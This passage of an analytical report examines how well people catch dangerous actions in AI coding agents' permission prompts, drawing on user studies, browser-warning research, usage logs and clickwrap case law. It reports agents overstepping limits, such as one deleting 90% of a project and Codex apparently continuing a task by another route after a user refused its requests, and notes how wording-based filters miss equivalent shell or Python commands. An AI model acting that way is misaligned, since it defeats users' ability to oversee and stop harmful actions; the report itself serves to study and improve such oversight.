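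Unlike an ordinary confirmation prompt, that alert appeared only when something was wrong, and participants had to acknowledge it but not necessarily accept or refuse an action. An ordinary prompt gives users even less of a hint, since it looks the same for safe and dangerous actions. But noticing nothing unusual is not quite the same as approving an attack, and people can refuse an action merely because they don't want it, so the 8.6% can't be compared directly with the catch rates above.

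*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, in which people reading an agent's record of its steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. This is a reason for caution about the more hopeful result for redesigned approval screens, since reviewers can become faster and more confident without catching more errors.

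### How rarity lowers the catch rate

Dangerous requests are far less common in ordinary use than in most of these experiments. In the illustrative Codex snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the automated reviewer refused 7 of the 720 actions that reached it, about 1%. The reviewer may have refused some safe actions and missed some dangerous ones, but its refusal rate is far below the 34% to 50% of requests that were dangerous in the game and the two smaller experiments.

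Research on visual search gives good reason to think that people are more likely to miss dangerous actions when those actions are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change.

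Signal detection theory, which Caruso and colleagues use, separates these two things. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person tells dangerous requests from safe ones. The criterion is how suspicious a request must look before the person refuses it. If suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for safe and dangerous requests, then

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(share of safe requests refused),

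where z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. People who saw the conventional prompt in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* refused 45% of unsafe requests and 8.3% of safe ones. Their d′ is therefore −0.126 − (−1.383), or about 1.26.

Suppose the same people, with the same d′, start work where nearly every request is safe, and become more reluctant to refuse. If they refuse only 3% of safe requests, which is also the share of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse in practice, their catch rate falls to about 27%. If they refuse only 1%, it falls to about 14%. The second figure is close to Anthropic's 13.6% partly by luck, because the tasks and the people were different. But the calculation shows that a reviewer can go from catching almost half of dangerous requests to one in seven without getting any worse at recognizing danger.

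Visual search is an imperfect comparison because looking for a knife in an X-ray image is not much like reading a command. Caruso and colleagues also found signs that small studies with weak effects had gone unpublished, so the average effect may be too large. The shift was bigger when participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Agent users rarely get such clear feedback, which should weaken the effect, though when nothing breaks after an approval, they may feel they were right to approve.

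In a second group in Yan, a model approved eight of the 18 actions by itself and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. Overreach made up 70% of what these 44 people saw, compared with 39% for the people who were asked about every action. The second group refused 54% of the overreach, slightly less than the other group's 60%, though they should have refused more if rarity were all that mattered. The groups were small and overreach was common in both, so this is weak evidence about what happens when only 1% of requests are overreach. It does suggest that sending people fewer prompts won't automatically make them stricter.

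### Stakes, expertise and knowing about the test

Participants in these experiments had little to lose. Anthropic's testers worked in an environment that held nothing of their own, and some may have reasoned, correctly, that a destructive command there would not harm them. Yan's participants received $10 for a task of about 11 minutes involving an imaginary traveler's money and messages. People guarding their own photographs or bank account would probably take more care, so in this respect the experiments may understate how often real users refuse. None of the studies varied the stakes to measure this effect.

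People usually catch more dangerous actions when they know they are being tested. The game's players were looking for threats, while Anthropic's testers did not know that their approvals mattered. The difference is clearest for obvious dangers. Players caught 88% of blatantly destructive commands, but Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of commands that the company describes as clearly dangerous. The two sets of commands may not have been equally obvious, and the players chose to play, many probably after reading about the game on a forum for programmers. Even so, a lack of technical knowledge alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Users at work have even less warning of a dangerous request than Anthropic's testers did, because nobody has told them that an evaluation is under way.

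The evidence on expertise is discouraging. In Li and colleagues' experiment, technical professionals noticed the attacks slightly less often than other participants under all three types of warning, although the groups were too small to show that expertise does harm. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professional radiologists or security screeners in how much rarity shifted their answers. People without a software background did well in Yan's study, but they were judging whether an assistant should read private messages, which requires no technical training. Experts have an advantage in judging a command like "python3 setup.py" only if they open the script.

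Participants in these experiments stood to lose nothing by approving a harmful action, so the experiments don't measure who bears the loss. The catch rate alone can't show whether prompts leave users better off. In the earlier example of ten bad deletions at $300 each, the user pays $1,500 without prompts. With prompts, the user pays the full cost of every bad deletion they approve. That comes to about $1,000 if they catch two-thirds of the deletions, as in the game. At the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, they pay about $2,600, even though the prompts have prevented some harm. Under those terms, users gain from being asked only if they catch more than half of the dangerous actions.

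## Why people approve actions they should refuse

A user can stop a dangerous action only if the software shows a prompt and its text reveals the danger. The user then has to look at the text, understand it and refuse. If no prompt appears, the action runs. If a later step fails, the user will probably approve the action.

The catch rate is the product of five probabilities:

catch rate = P(prompt appears) × P(text reveals danger) × P(user looks) × P(user understands) × P(user refuses)

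Each probability covers only the cases in which every earlier step succeeded. For example, P(user understands) is the share of users who understand the danger among those who looked at a prompt that revealed it.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 dangerous actions, and each step needed to stop one works 90% of the time, except that only 30% of prompts reveal the danger. Prompts appear for 900 of the actions, and 270 of those prompts reveal the danger. Users look at 243 of them, understand 219 and refuse 197, so the catch rate is about 20%. If users looked every time, it would rise only to 22%. Even if a prompt appeared before every action and users never made a mistake, they would catch no more than 30%. Revealing the danger in 60% of prompts would double the catch rate to 39%.

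The formula leaves out lucky refusals, such as when someone turns down a harmful command only because it looks unfamiliar. People refused 6% to 8% of safe requests in two of the experiments described above, so some of their refusals of dangerous requests were probably lucky. Changing one step can also affect another. Adding prompts makes it more likely that one will appear before a dangerous action, but users may then look at each prompt less carefully.

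### Dangerous actions that run without a prompt

Many dangerous requests never reach a reviewer in ordinary use, although all of them did in the experiments on catch rates. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports about 13 agent products, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most come from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and report bugs. In 158 of the 290 reports, an agent had done confirmed harm. The rest described a working attack or a flaw with no demonstrated damage.

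Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported cases. These include the 80 cases of automatic approval and the 31 uninformative prompts mentioned earlier, with a few cases involving both. In about three-quarters of the 105, nobody had a chance to look at the action because it was approved automatically.

These figures probably understate inattention. A programmer who glances at a clear warning, approves the action and loses a folder may be too embarrassed to file a bug report. The paper also has no category for people who approved an informative prompt without reading it.

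Some users turn off protection for one task and then leave it off. One user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, disabled its deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

In other cases the user had changed nothing, but the software failed to flag the action for confirmation. Agents usually have built-in tools for reading and editing files, and they can also run shell commands. In 77 reports, rules that covered the built-in tools did not cover the shell, so an agent that could not open a file with a built-in tool could print its contents with a shell command. In 52 reports, a filter checked shell commands, but only by their wording. A filter that stops "rm", the usual command for deleting files, may let through a line of Python that deletes the same files.

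### What the text of a command leaves out

When a prompt does appear, users may find it hard to tell from it what the agent is about to do. In one example from the same paper, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a single file. The prompt showed a shell script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and then searched for both words. The script was harmless, but a user would need to know shell syntax to see that. One option was to approve and never be asked again about "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. A user who chose it just to get past an unreadable prompt would also have turned off later prompts for that command.

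*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much it matters that prompts show commands and not their effects. The reviewers in the study were automated systems, not people. One example is "make clean && make", which normally deletes old build files and builds the program again. What it deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell whether it will remove just the build folder, as it does in one project, or the source code and the project's entire history, as it does in another.

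The CAPER system saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace and runs the command in a sealed container with no network access. It then gives a language model a short report that includes which files changed, whether the command read any passwords and whether it tried to contact an outside address. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the result. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

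The researchers first tested CAPER on 682 programming tasks where the obvious approach causes harm, such as leaking a password. With no reviewer, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. Five systems that judged from text reduced this to between 14.8% and 18.8%, while CAPER reduced it to 6.7%. Seeing the effects therefore prevented about two-thirds of the harm, compared with a quarter for the best text-based system.

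That comparison could partly reflect differences in how strict the systems were. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe version. Both versions had the same request, command and files, except that in the dangerous one the program the command ran also deleted or overwrote something it shouldn't have. A reviewer that sees only the request and the command will refuse both versions equally often, apart from chance. Its d′, the sensitivity measure introduced earlier, is therefore zero, and it can prevent more harm only by blocking more safe work.

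The results largely fit this reasoning. Without the report of effects, CAPER's reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the safe twins, and harm fell to 7.8%. The researchers also asked the model to predict each command's effects from the command and the files it mentioned. Harm fell to 3.9%, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

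Claude Code's automated check also did poorly on these tasks. When it ran on an OpenAI model, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when CAPER replaced it on the same model. In Anthropic's test, the company's own version blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands. Much of that success evidently depends on the danger being visible in the text.

Unlike the model, a programmer may remember what a Makefile contains or open it to check. But someone who judges "make clean" by its wording faces the same limit as the model, however carefully they read. A user who refuses anything uncertain will stop a lot of useful work, as the model did.

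Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though, because Anthropic's testers approved 86% of commands that the company describes as clearly dangerous. Most of those mistakes must have happened at a later step.

### What browser warnings taught researchers about attention

People pay less attention to a signal that keeps appearing and rarely matters. Psychologists call this habituation, and computer scientists were studying it in web browsers long before today's AI agents existed.

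A browser shows a full-page warning when a site is listed as spreading malicious software (malware) or stealing passwords by posing as another site (phishing). It also shows one, called an SSL warning, when it can't confirm that a supposedly secure connection leads to the right site. In laboratory studies, most people clicked through SSL warnings, and many security experts came to regard users as oblivious.

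Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, found that the experts were too pessimistic. They recorded what people did when Firefox or Chrome showed them a warning during everyday browsing, more than 25 million times in all. The share of warnings that users clicked through varied enormously:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
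| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Laboratory volunteers were probably less careful than people using their own computers. In one of the older studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting influenced their decision to click through, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers may have felt the same way.

Clickthrough rates probably differed between types of warning partly because some types were right more often. Nearly every malware or phishing warning was correct. SSL warnings often appeared because a website's owner had set something up badly, so clicking through was often reasonable. Earlier research had found such false alarms on 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites. Akhawe and Felt couldn't tell which SSL warnings signaled a real attack, so Chrome's 70% clickthrough rate for these warnings is not the share of attacks that users missed.

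The gap of 37 percentage points between the two browsers' click-through rates for SSL warnings is harder to explain. Part of it may arise because Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Someone who turned away from one site but visited another nine times would click through one of two warnings in Firefox and nine of ten in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when it couldn't verify them, including PayPal, so its users had no chance to heed a warning there. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this blocking could account for up to 15 points of the gap.

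The design of the warning mattered too. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) showed a random group of Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning. These users clicked through 56% of the time, compared with 68% for Chrome's usual warning. After allowing for an extra confirmation window that the copy lacked, the researchers attributed between a third and a half of the gap between the two browsers to design. Requiring a second click had almost no effect, since 98% of those who made the first click also made the second. Adding pictures of a policeman or a criminal staring at the user also changed little.

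Google then redesigned the warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie et al., 2015) describes a version with simpler wording, a bright blue button for turning back, and a link labeled "Advanced" that hid the option to continue. In a randomized experiment, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 31% to 58%. After the general release it rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

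Almost all of the improvement came from the layout; the new wording in the old layout raised the figure by only about one point. The redesign got more people to refuse, but most still didn't understand why they should. In a survey that offered two possible consequences of ignoring the warning, 49% picked the correct one, which was better than the 38% for Chrome's old wording but no better than guessing.

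This approach suits warnings that people should nearly always heed, but it suits agent confirmations less well because most of the actions agents ask to take are safe. A prompt that steered users toward refusing would interrupt a lot of useful work and might lead users to turn prompts off.

### How attention falls over days and weeks

The browser studies gave only indirect evidence of habituation. Chrome users clicked through the most common SSL error more often than the expired-certificate error (82% versus 57%), and did so faster. They may have stopped paying attention to the common error, or the expired-certificate error may have surprised them more because it often appears on a site that used to work.

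In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) showed 15 people computer warnings on five consecutive days while recording their brain activity and eye movements. As a warning was repeated, activity fell in brain regions that process what people see, and participants' eyes paused on fewer parts of the warning. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the five days. It fell more slowly for warnings whose color, symbol or animation kept changing. *From Warning to Wallpaper* had already reported the same advantage for changing warnings, based on brain scans of 25 people and, in a second experiment, the cursor movements of 80 people.

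Viewing hundreds of images in a scanner is not much like using a computer, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on people's own phones. Every weekday, students installed and ranked three apps from an online app store, which listed the permissions each app requested before installation. The researchers had told the students not to install any app that requested one of four permissions, which included charging purchases to their credit card and deleting their photos. The students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before they could start.

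At first, participants rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end of the third week, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%.

This experiment comes close to isolating whether users look at the warning. The screen listed the forbidden permission, the students had shown that they knew the rule, and they could refuse with little inconvenience by choosing another app. Some may have stopped caring after nothing bad happened, but that wouldn't explain why a change of color or animation made such a difference. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, whereas a coding agent can produce hundreds of prompts in one session. The decline Anthropic found within sessions fits the same pattern.

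Later work suggests that people can become habituated to a warning they have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, two in the field and one with brain scans. Participants who had grown used to routine notifications also paid less attention to a new security warning that resembled them, and this could happen even if they consciously knew the difference. The effect was weaker when the new warning looked different or required a different kind of response. An agent's prompt usually has the same box and buttons whether the action is running a test or deleting a database, so hundreds of safe requests may train users to ignore the first dangerous one.

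Users may also be busy with something else when the prompt appears. Sophos' *Why people ignore security alerts up to 87% of the time* (2016) cites research showing that people perform worse when they attempt several tasks at once, even easy ones. Someone who leaves an agent running while answering email has to switch tasks each time it asks for permission.

### What programmers say about approving

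Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they use agents and then ran a broader survey of 115. Several described habituation without using the word. One had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests began to look alike. Another clicks through repeated prompts without looking at them closely.

Deadlines had a similar effect. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, said they let the agent write the code, then tested and shipped it without reading anything. Another said they often approve requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

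Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. The researchers think the true share is probably higher, because people tend not to notice or admit such a change. The sample came from professional contacts and online forums, so it may not represent programmers in general.

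The study casts some doubt on how well users understand what they approve. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behave. But in the earlier interviews, almost half of the interviewees described only partial understanding or none. One had approved an action, but the agent did something different from what they expected.

Even users who read and understand a request may approve an action they should refuse. Refusing can stall the job, and a user who expects no harm may not think the delay worthwhile. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of a faster tool. Technical skill may also make people more willing to take risks. Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, offers no extra protection against fake websites. Yet in Akhawe and Felt's data, Firefox users on Linux clicked through 35% of phishing warnings, while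 Firefox users on Windows clicked through 9%.

A refusal doesn't always prevent the harm either. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but continued the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. If an agent can reach the same result by another route, the share of harmful actions that users refuse will overstate how much harm the prompts prevent.

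### When people do read prompts

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% of programmers said they checked more carefully when an action would write or delete something or give the agent greater control of the system, and 64% said they did when the request was unexpected. Some interviewees paid less attention when the agent was confined to a sandbox, which is sensible if the sandbox holds nothing valuable. These are self-reports, and Anthropic's testers might have given similar answers before approving most of the dangerous commands.

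Evidence from actual behavior suggests that people become less careful when warnings appear often. Most Chrome users saw no more than one SSL warning a month, and the improvement from Google's redesign lasted at least four months. The students in the phone experiment saw almost five warnings a day, and those whose warnings always looked the same became much less careful within three weeks. The two studies differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the brain-scan findings on repetition and rest.

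People also respond to details if they don't have to go looking for them. Chrome named the specific SSL error in its main warning, and click-through differed by 24 percentage points between the most common error and an expired certificate. Firefox put the details in a second window, where users accepted every type of error at a similar rate. Chrome users opened the link to further explanation for only 1.6% of warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened the "Technical Details". If an agent prompt hides a script's contents behind a link, users will probably rarely open it.

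If an agent asks to delete a live database while correcting a spelling mistake, the user has a good chance of noticing, because the request is unexpected and its wording makes the danger clear. But "npm run analyze", the command that players of the browser game missed most often, looks like something a programmer approves several times a day.

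## What usage logs show about approval without review

Companies that make agents hold millions of records of users' approvals. The easiest statistic to compute from them is the approval rate, the share of confirmation prompts that users approve. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a rate of 97% for Claude Code, after reporting 93% in an earlier article.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

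Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those five and approves the other 995, for an approval rate of 99.5%. Someone who approves everything by reflex has a rate of 100%, only half a percentage point higher.

In general,

approval rate = 1 − [p × catch rate + (1 − p) × f],

where p is the share of requests that are dangerous and f is the share of safe requests that the user refuses. If p is 0.5%, f has far more influence than the catch rate. Claude Code's 97% means that users refuse 30 of every 1,000 prompts. If five of the 1,000 are dangerous, the 30 refusals could include all of them or none, so the figure is compatible with any catch rate.

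The figure of five in 1,000 is invented, but dangerous requests may well be that rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through the company's public programming interface are irreversible. Users presumably wanted most of these actions, since they include ordinary emails to customers.

The overall approval rate can be a misleading measure of how well people catch unsafe requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people caught 45% of unsafe requests with the conventional prompt and 76% with the redesigned screen. If only 0.5% of requests were unsafe, the same people would approve about 91.5% of all requests with the conventional prompt and 85.5% with the redesigned screen. Only about 0.15 points of that six-point drop would come from refusing more unsafe requests, and the rest would come from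 refusing more safe ones.

Some designers nonetheless treat a high approval rate as a preference for fewer check-ins. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a system that adjusts how often a coding agent checks in. In one test, the system inferred this preference from a simulated user's 95% approval rate and stopped asking about low-risk plans, though it still asked about security-sensitive files. It would presumably also ask the perfect reviewer described above less often. Salerno and colleagues warn against this inference, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

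### Signals that say more

Other measures better indicate whether users looked at what they approved, although for each one, a result suggesting that they didn't could have an innocent explanation. The cutoffs in this table are only examples.

| Signal | How to compute it | What it may suggest | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Seconds from prompt to answer, divided by the length of the request, for each level of risk | The user answered too fast to have read the request | The user recognized a familiar command |
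| Refusal rate by risk level | Refusals divided by prompts at each level of risk | Similar rates at every level mean the user isn't separating risky requests from safe ones | The user had asked for the risky actions |
| Change over a session | Decision time and refusal rate in the first 20 prompts and in later ones, for the same user | Attention is falling | Later requests repeat earlier ones |
| Opening of details | Share of prompts where the user opened the script or explanation before answering | The user judges requests by their wording | The user wrote the script or read it in another window |
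| Approval followed by undo or complaint | Share of approved actions that the user reverses or objects to within ten minutes | The user didn't understand what they approved | The user understood the action but disliked the result |
| Bursts of approvals | Share of approvals given within two seconds of the previous one | The user is clearing a queue | The agent sent several near-identical requests at once |
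| Growth of allow rules | Number and breadth of each user's rules, month by month | The user is tired of prompts | The rules cover only harmless commands, or the agent works in a sandbox |

Decision time is most informative when it is very short. People read ordinary prose at roughly four words a second, so a user who approves an unfamiliar 120-word script after a second and a half can't have read it. Users may also approve a command quickly because they already know it, which an analyst can partly rule out by counting only commands that the user has never approved before. A long decision time is much weaker evidence that the user read the script, because the user may have been away from the screen.

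According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, Claude Code can record how long each action waited for a permission decision and, for actions that ran, the size of the request. But it records waiting times only through a test feature that is off by default, and the logs leave out the text of commands unless an administrator turns that on. Without that text, an employer can count fast approvals but can't tell whether they were for running tests or deleting a database.

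Comparing refusal rates across risk levels requires grading the risk of each request. A model can grade millions of requests, but it will make some of the same mistakes as users, particularly when the danger is in a file that the command runs. Even perfect grading wouldn't show what share of harmful actions users catch, because a user who asked for a database to be deleted is right to approve its deletion. Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting dangerous actions that they know the user should refuse.

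Users undo agents' work and complain about it often enough to study. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code saves checkpoints of the conversation and files that users can rewind to. Complaints appear in the conversation itself. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' coding sessions, found that users pushed back after about 46% of their instructions to the agent. That rate is far higher than the 3% of permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse, so programmers are clearly willing to object to an agent's work. Most of their complaints may be about poor code, though. To use complaints as a sign of careless approval, an analyst would have to match each one to a specific approved action.

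### What Claude Code users approved and rejected

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The company thinks many users click through permission prompts by reflex and look harder at plans.

That may be true, but the gap could arise even if users paid equal attention to plans and permission prompts. A plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject it over any one of them. If a plan contained 16 independent choices and users objected to each 3% of the time, they would reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, of plans. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to improve it before work starts. Once a user approves a plan, the permission prompts that follow should mostly cover steps the user has already accepted.

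Users may also see plans as theirs to decide. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while the agent makes most of those about how to do it. Users who review a plan are deciding what to do, while those who review a shell command are mostly deciding how to do it.

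Users' settings are better evidence that many have given up on reviewing commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and Anthropic says this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule has a very broad one, or only of users with a rule, in which case about half do.

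Two other figures are easy to read too much into. Anthropic found that 62% of users had, at least once, either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, but "don't ask again" may silence only a single harmless command. The company also found that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, but that figure doesn't separate sessions on a programmer's main computer from any that run in a sandbox with nothing valuable in it.

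These settings also distort the approval rate, because an action that runs without a prompt doesn't count toward it. Suppose a user approves 970 of 1,000 prompts, then writes a rule that automatically allows the 600 harmless commands among them, which they had always approved. They now approve 370 of the remaining 400, so their approval rate falls from 97% to 92.5% although they are no more careful than before. Someone who switches to bypass mode drops out of the figure altogether. The 97% therefore leaves out the growing number of actions that users are not asked to approve.

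### How experienced users approve and interrupt

Anthropic's February study suggests a more favorable reading, in which experienced users supervise the agent by interrupting it instead of approving each action. The study covers people who began using Claude Code after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.

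Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, counters that they still don't intervene much more often than new users. The interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but 91% of experienced users' turns still run without an interruption. In the independent sessions *SWE-chat* examined, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, closer to the rate for Anthropic's new users.

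Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the list has no separate category for stopping a harmful action. An interruption can also come too late. A user watching closely can stop a long rewrite halfway through, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before they have read it.

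The change with experience has other possible causes. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's settings at the time steered new users toward approving each action. The most experienced users were also unusually active. Anyone who signed up after September 19 and reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February averaged about five sessions a day. Some may have supervised the agent this way from the start. More experience with an agent also doesn't always seem to bring more interruptions. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

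The February study also advises governments not to require approval of every action, since this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its data support part of that advice, because many experienced users stop approving actions one at a time. But the researchers did not measure how much harm each style of supervision prevented, so they can't show that watching an agent and interrupting it when needed protects users as well as approving each action does.

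### Supervision habits and missing records

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how they supervise coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). They asked how often the developers approved each of seven kinds of action without close review, and 64% often did so for at least one kind. The share for any single kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services.

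Developers who reviewed code closely were not much more careful about approving actions. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. This lack of review is serious because a dangerous command may leave no trace in the code. Developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, were the clearest exception. They were less likely to approve four kinds of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

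Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that better-informed developers may rely more on monitoring, which would fit Anthropic's account of experienced users, but the survey can't confirm this.

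These findings are self-reported, and approving a familiar, harmless action without close review can be sensible. The researchers also had to discard 380 of 583 responses, many because they were incomplete, duplicated or suspiciously fast. Still, the survey suggests that careful programmers also approve some actions by reflex.

Although 63% of the 203 developers required approval or a warning before risky actions, only 41 said they logged or audited what their agents did, so few could check their own habits afterwards. In Salerno and colleagues' separate survey, 58% said they wanted lasting records or audit logs. The lack of records could matter to users in a dispute, and 46% of Wu and colleagues' respondents already feared being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

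### Who holds the logs

An employer can collect much more than the transcripts on a programmer's own computer by having Claude Code send its records to a company server. Anthropic's list of log fields includes the time of each permission decision, the tool, the answer and whether a person or a setting gave it. The records also distinguish one-time approvals from permanent ones. Administrators can prevent employees from redirecting the data. Anthropic offers similar records for Cowork, its agent for general office work.

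Employers may want these logs partly as proof of consent. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026), a guide to the logs of OpenAI's coding agent, says an organization can use them to prove that every shell command either matched an approval rule or was explicitly approved by a human click. It recommends storing the logs where nobody can alter them. But an employee could use the timing of those clicks in their own defense. If the approvals came too fast for anyone to have read the requests, the employer may have to explain why it let the practice continue.

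Only the provider can compare large numbers of users across different companies. A user arguing that hardly anyone reads a particular prompt would need the provider's figures, and outside researchers largely depend on the provider too. In a program that Anthropic ran in 2026, each participating research group could analyze roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and potential misuse, but otherwise had no say in the findings. This gave the researchers real independence, though Anthropic still decided who got access and to which data.

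A provider that studies its logs can also weaken its own position in a dispute. Anthropic has written that prompts lead to "approval fatigue" and that many users probably click through them reflexively. If it argued that a user's click showed informed consent to a deletion, the user could quote both statements. The logs would help the user most if the law expected the company to design for foreseeable misuse, because they are evidence that the company had observed the behavior. Anthropic could answer that it responded by making the automated check the default. A company that knew the same thing and kept relying on prompts would have a weaker answer.

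Providers have an incentive not to measure how users respond to confirmation requests. Critics can cite Anthropic's figures because it computed and published them, while a provider that never measures decision times or refusal rates has no such figures for a user to quote. This incentive will be weaker if courts also consider what a provider could easily have learned from its own logs.

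## Clickwrap: how a click binds people who did not read

American courts have been deciding for more than two decades when a click on a website creates a contract, and they don't require proof that the customer read the terms. Under contract law, agreement depends on outward conduct, because the other party can't see what the customer was thinking. Signing a document normally binds even someone who never read it, since otherwise anyone could escape a contract by choosing not to read it.

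Before holding a user to online terms, courts require that the site give reasonably conspicuous notice of them and that the user do something, such as click a button, that unambiguously shows agreement. A user who never noticed the terms still has "inquiry notice" if a reasonably prudent person would have seen them and could have looked them up.

### What Netscape, Uber and ClassPass put on the screen

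In *Specht v. Netscape Commc'ns Corp* (2002), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, compared two Netscape downloads. Netscape's browser showed users the license and would not install until they clicked "Yes". Its add-on, SmartDownload, came from a page with promotional text and a "Download" button. Users had to scroll below the button to see an invitation to review and agree to the license.

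Users sued Netscape because they believed SmartDownload was reporting their downloads to the company. Netscape tried to send the case to private arbitration, as SmartDownload's license required. The court refused because clicking "Download" doesn't signal agreement to terms that the user has no reason to know about. Netscape couldn't rely on users clicking "Yes" to the browser's license either, since that license didn't mention SmartDownload.

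Uber did better in the Second Circuit's *Meyer v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2017). Spencer Meyer had signed up on his phone in 2014. The last screen had fields for his card details and a "REGISTER" button, and small black text below said that by creating an account he agreed to the terms, which were linked in blue. Meyer later sued over alleged price fixing, and said he didn't recall seeing the link and had never read the terms. The court acknowledged that many users won't read the terms, but said "that is the choice the user makes". It held that Meyer had agreed to arbitrate because the screen was uncluttered and the notice appeared close to the button, just as he was enrolling.

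In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against ClassPass, which sells access to gyms and fitness classes. Katherine Chabolla had bought a trial subscription in January 2020. ClassPass mentioned its terms on three screens, each time in small gray text with blue links, but two of the three judges found that she had not agreed to them on any screen.

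| Screen | Notice | Button she used | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clicking "Continue" or "Sign up with Facebook" means agreeing to the terms | Continue | The notice was below the Facebook button, where someone signing up by email had no reason to look |
| 2 | "By signing up" the user agrees to the terms | Continue | Nothing said that continuing meant signing up |
| 3 | "I agree to the Terms of Use", below a question about gift cards | Redeem now | Nothing connected the button to the terms, and it could seem to be about a gift card |

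The third judge, Jay Bybee, counted three notices and three clicks and would have enforced the terms. The majority replied that three faulty notices, even taken together, did not give proper notice.

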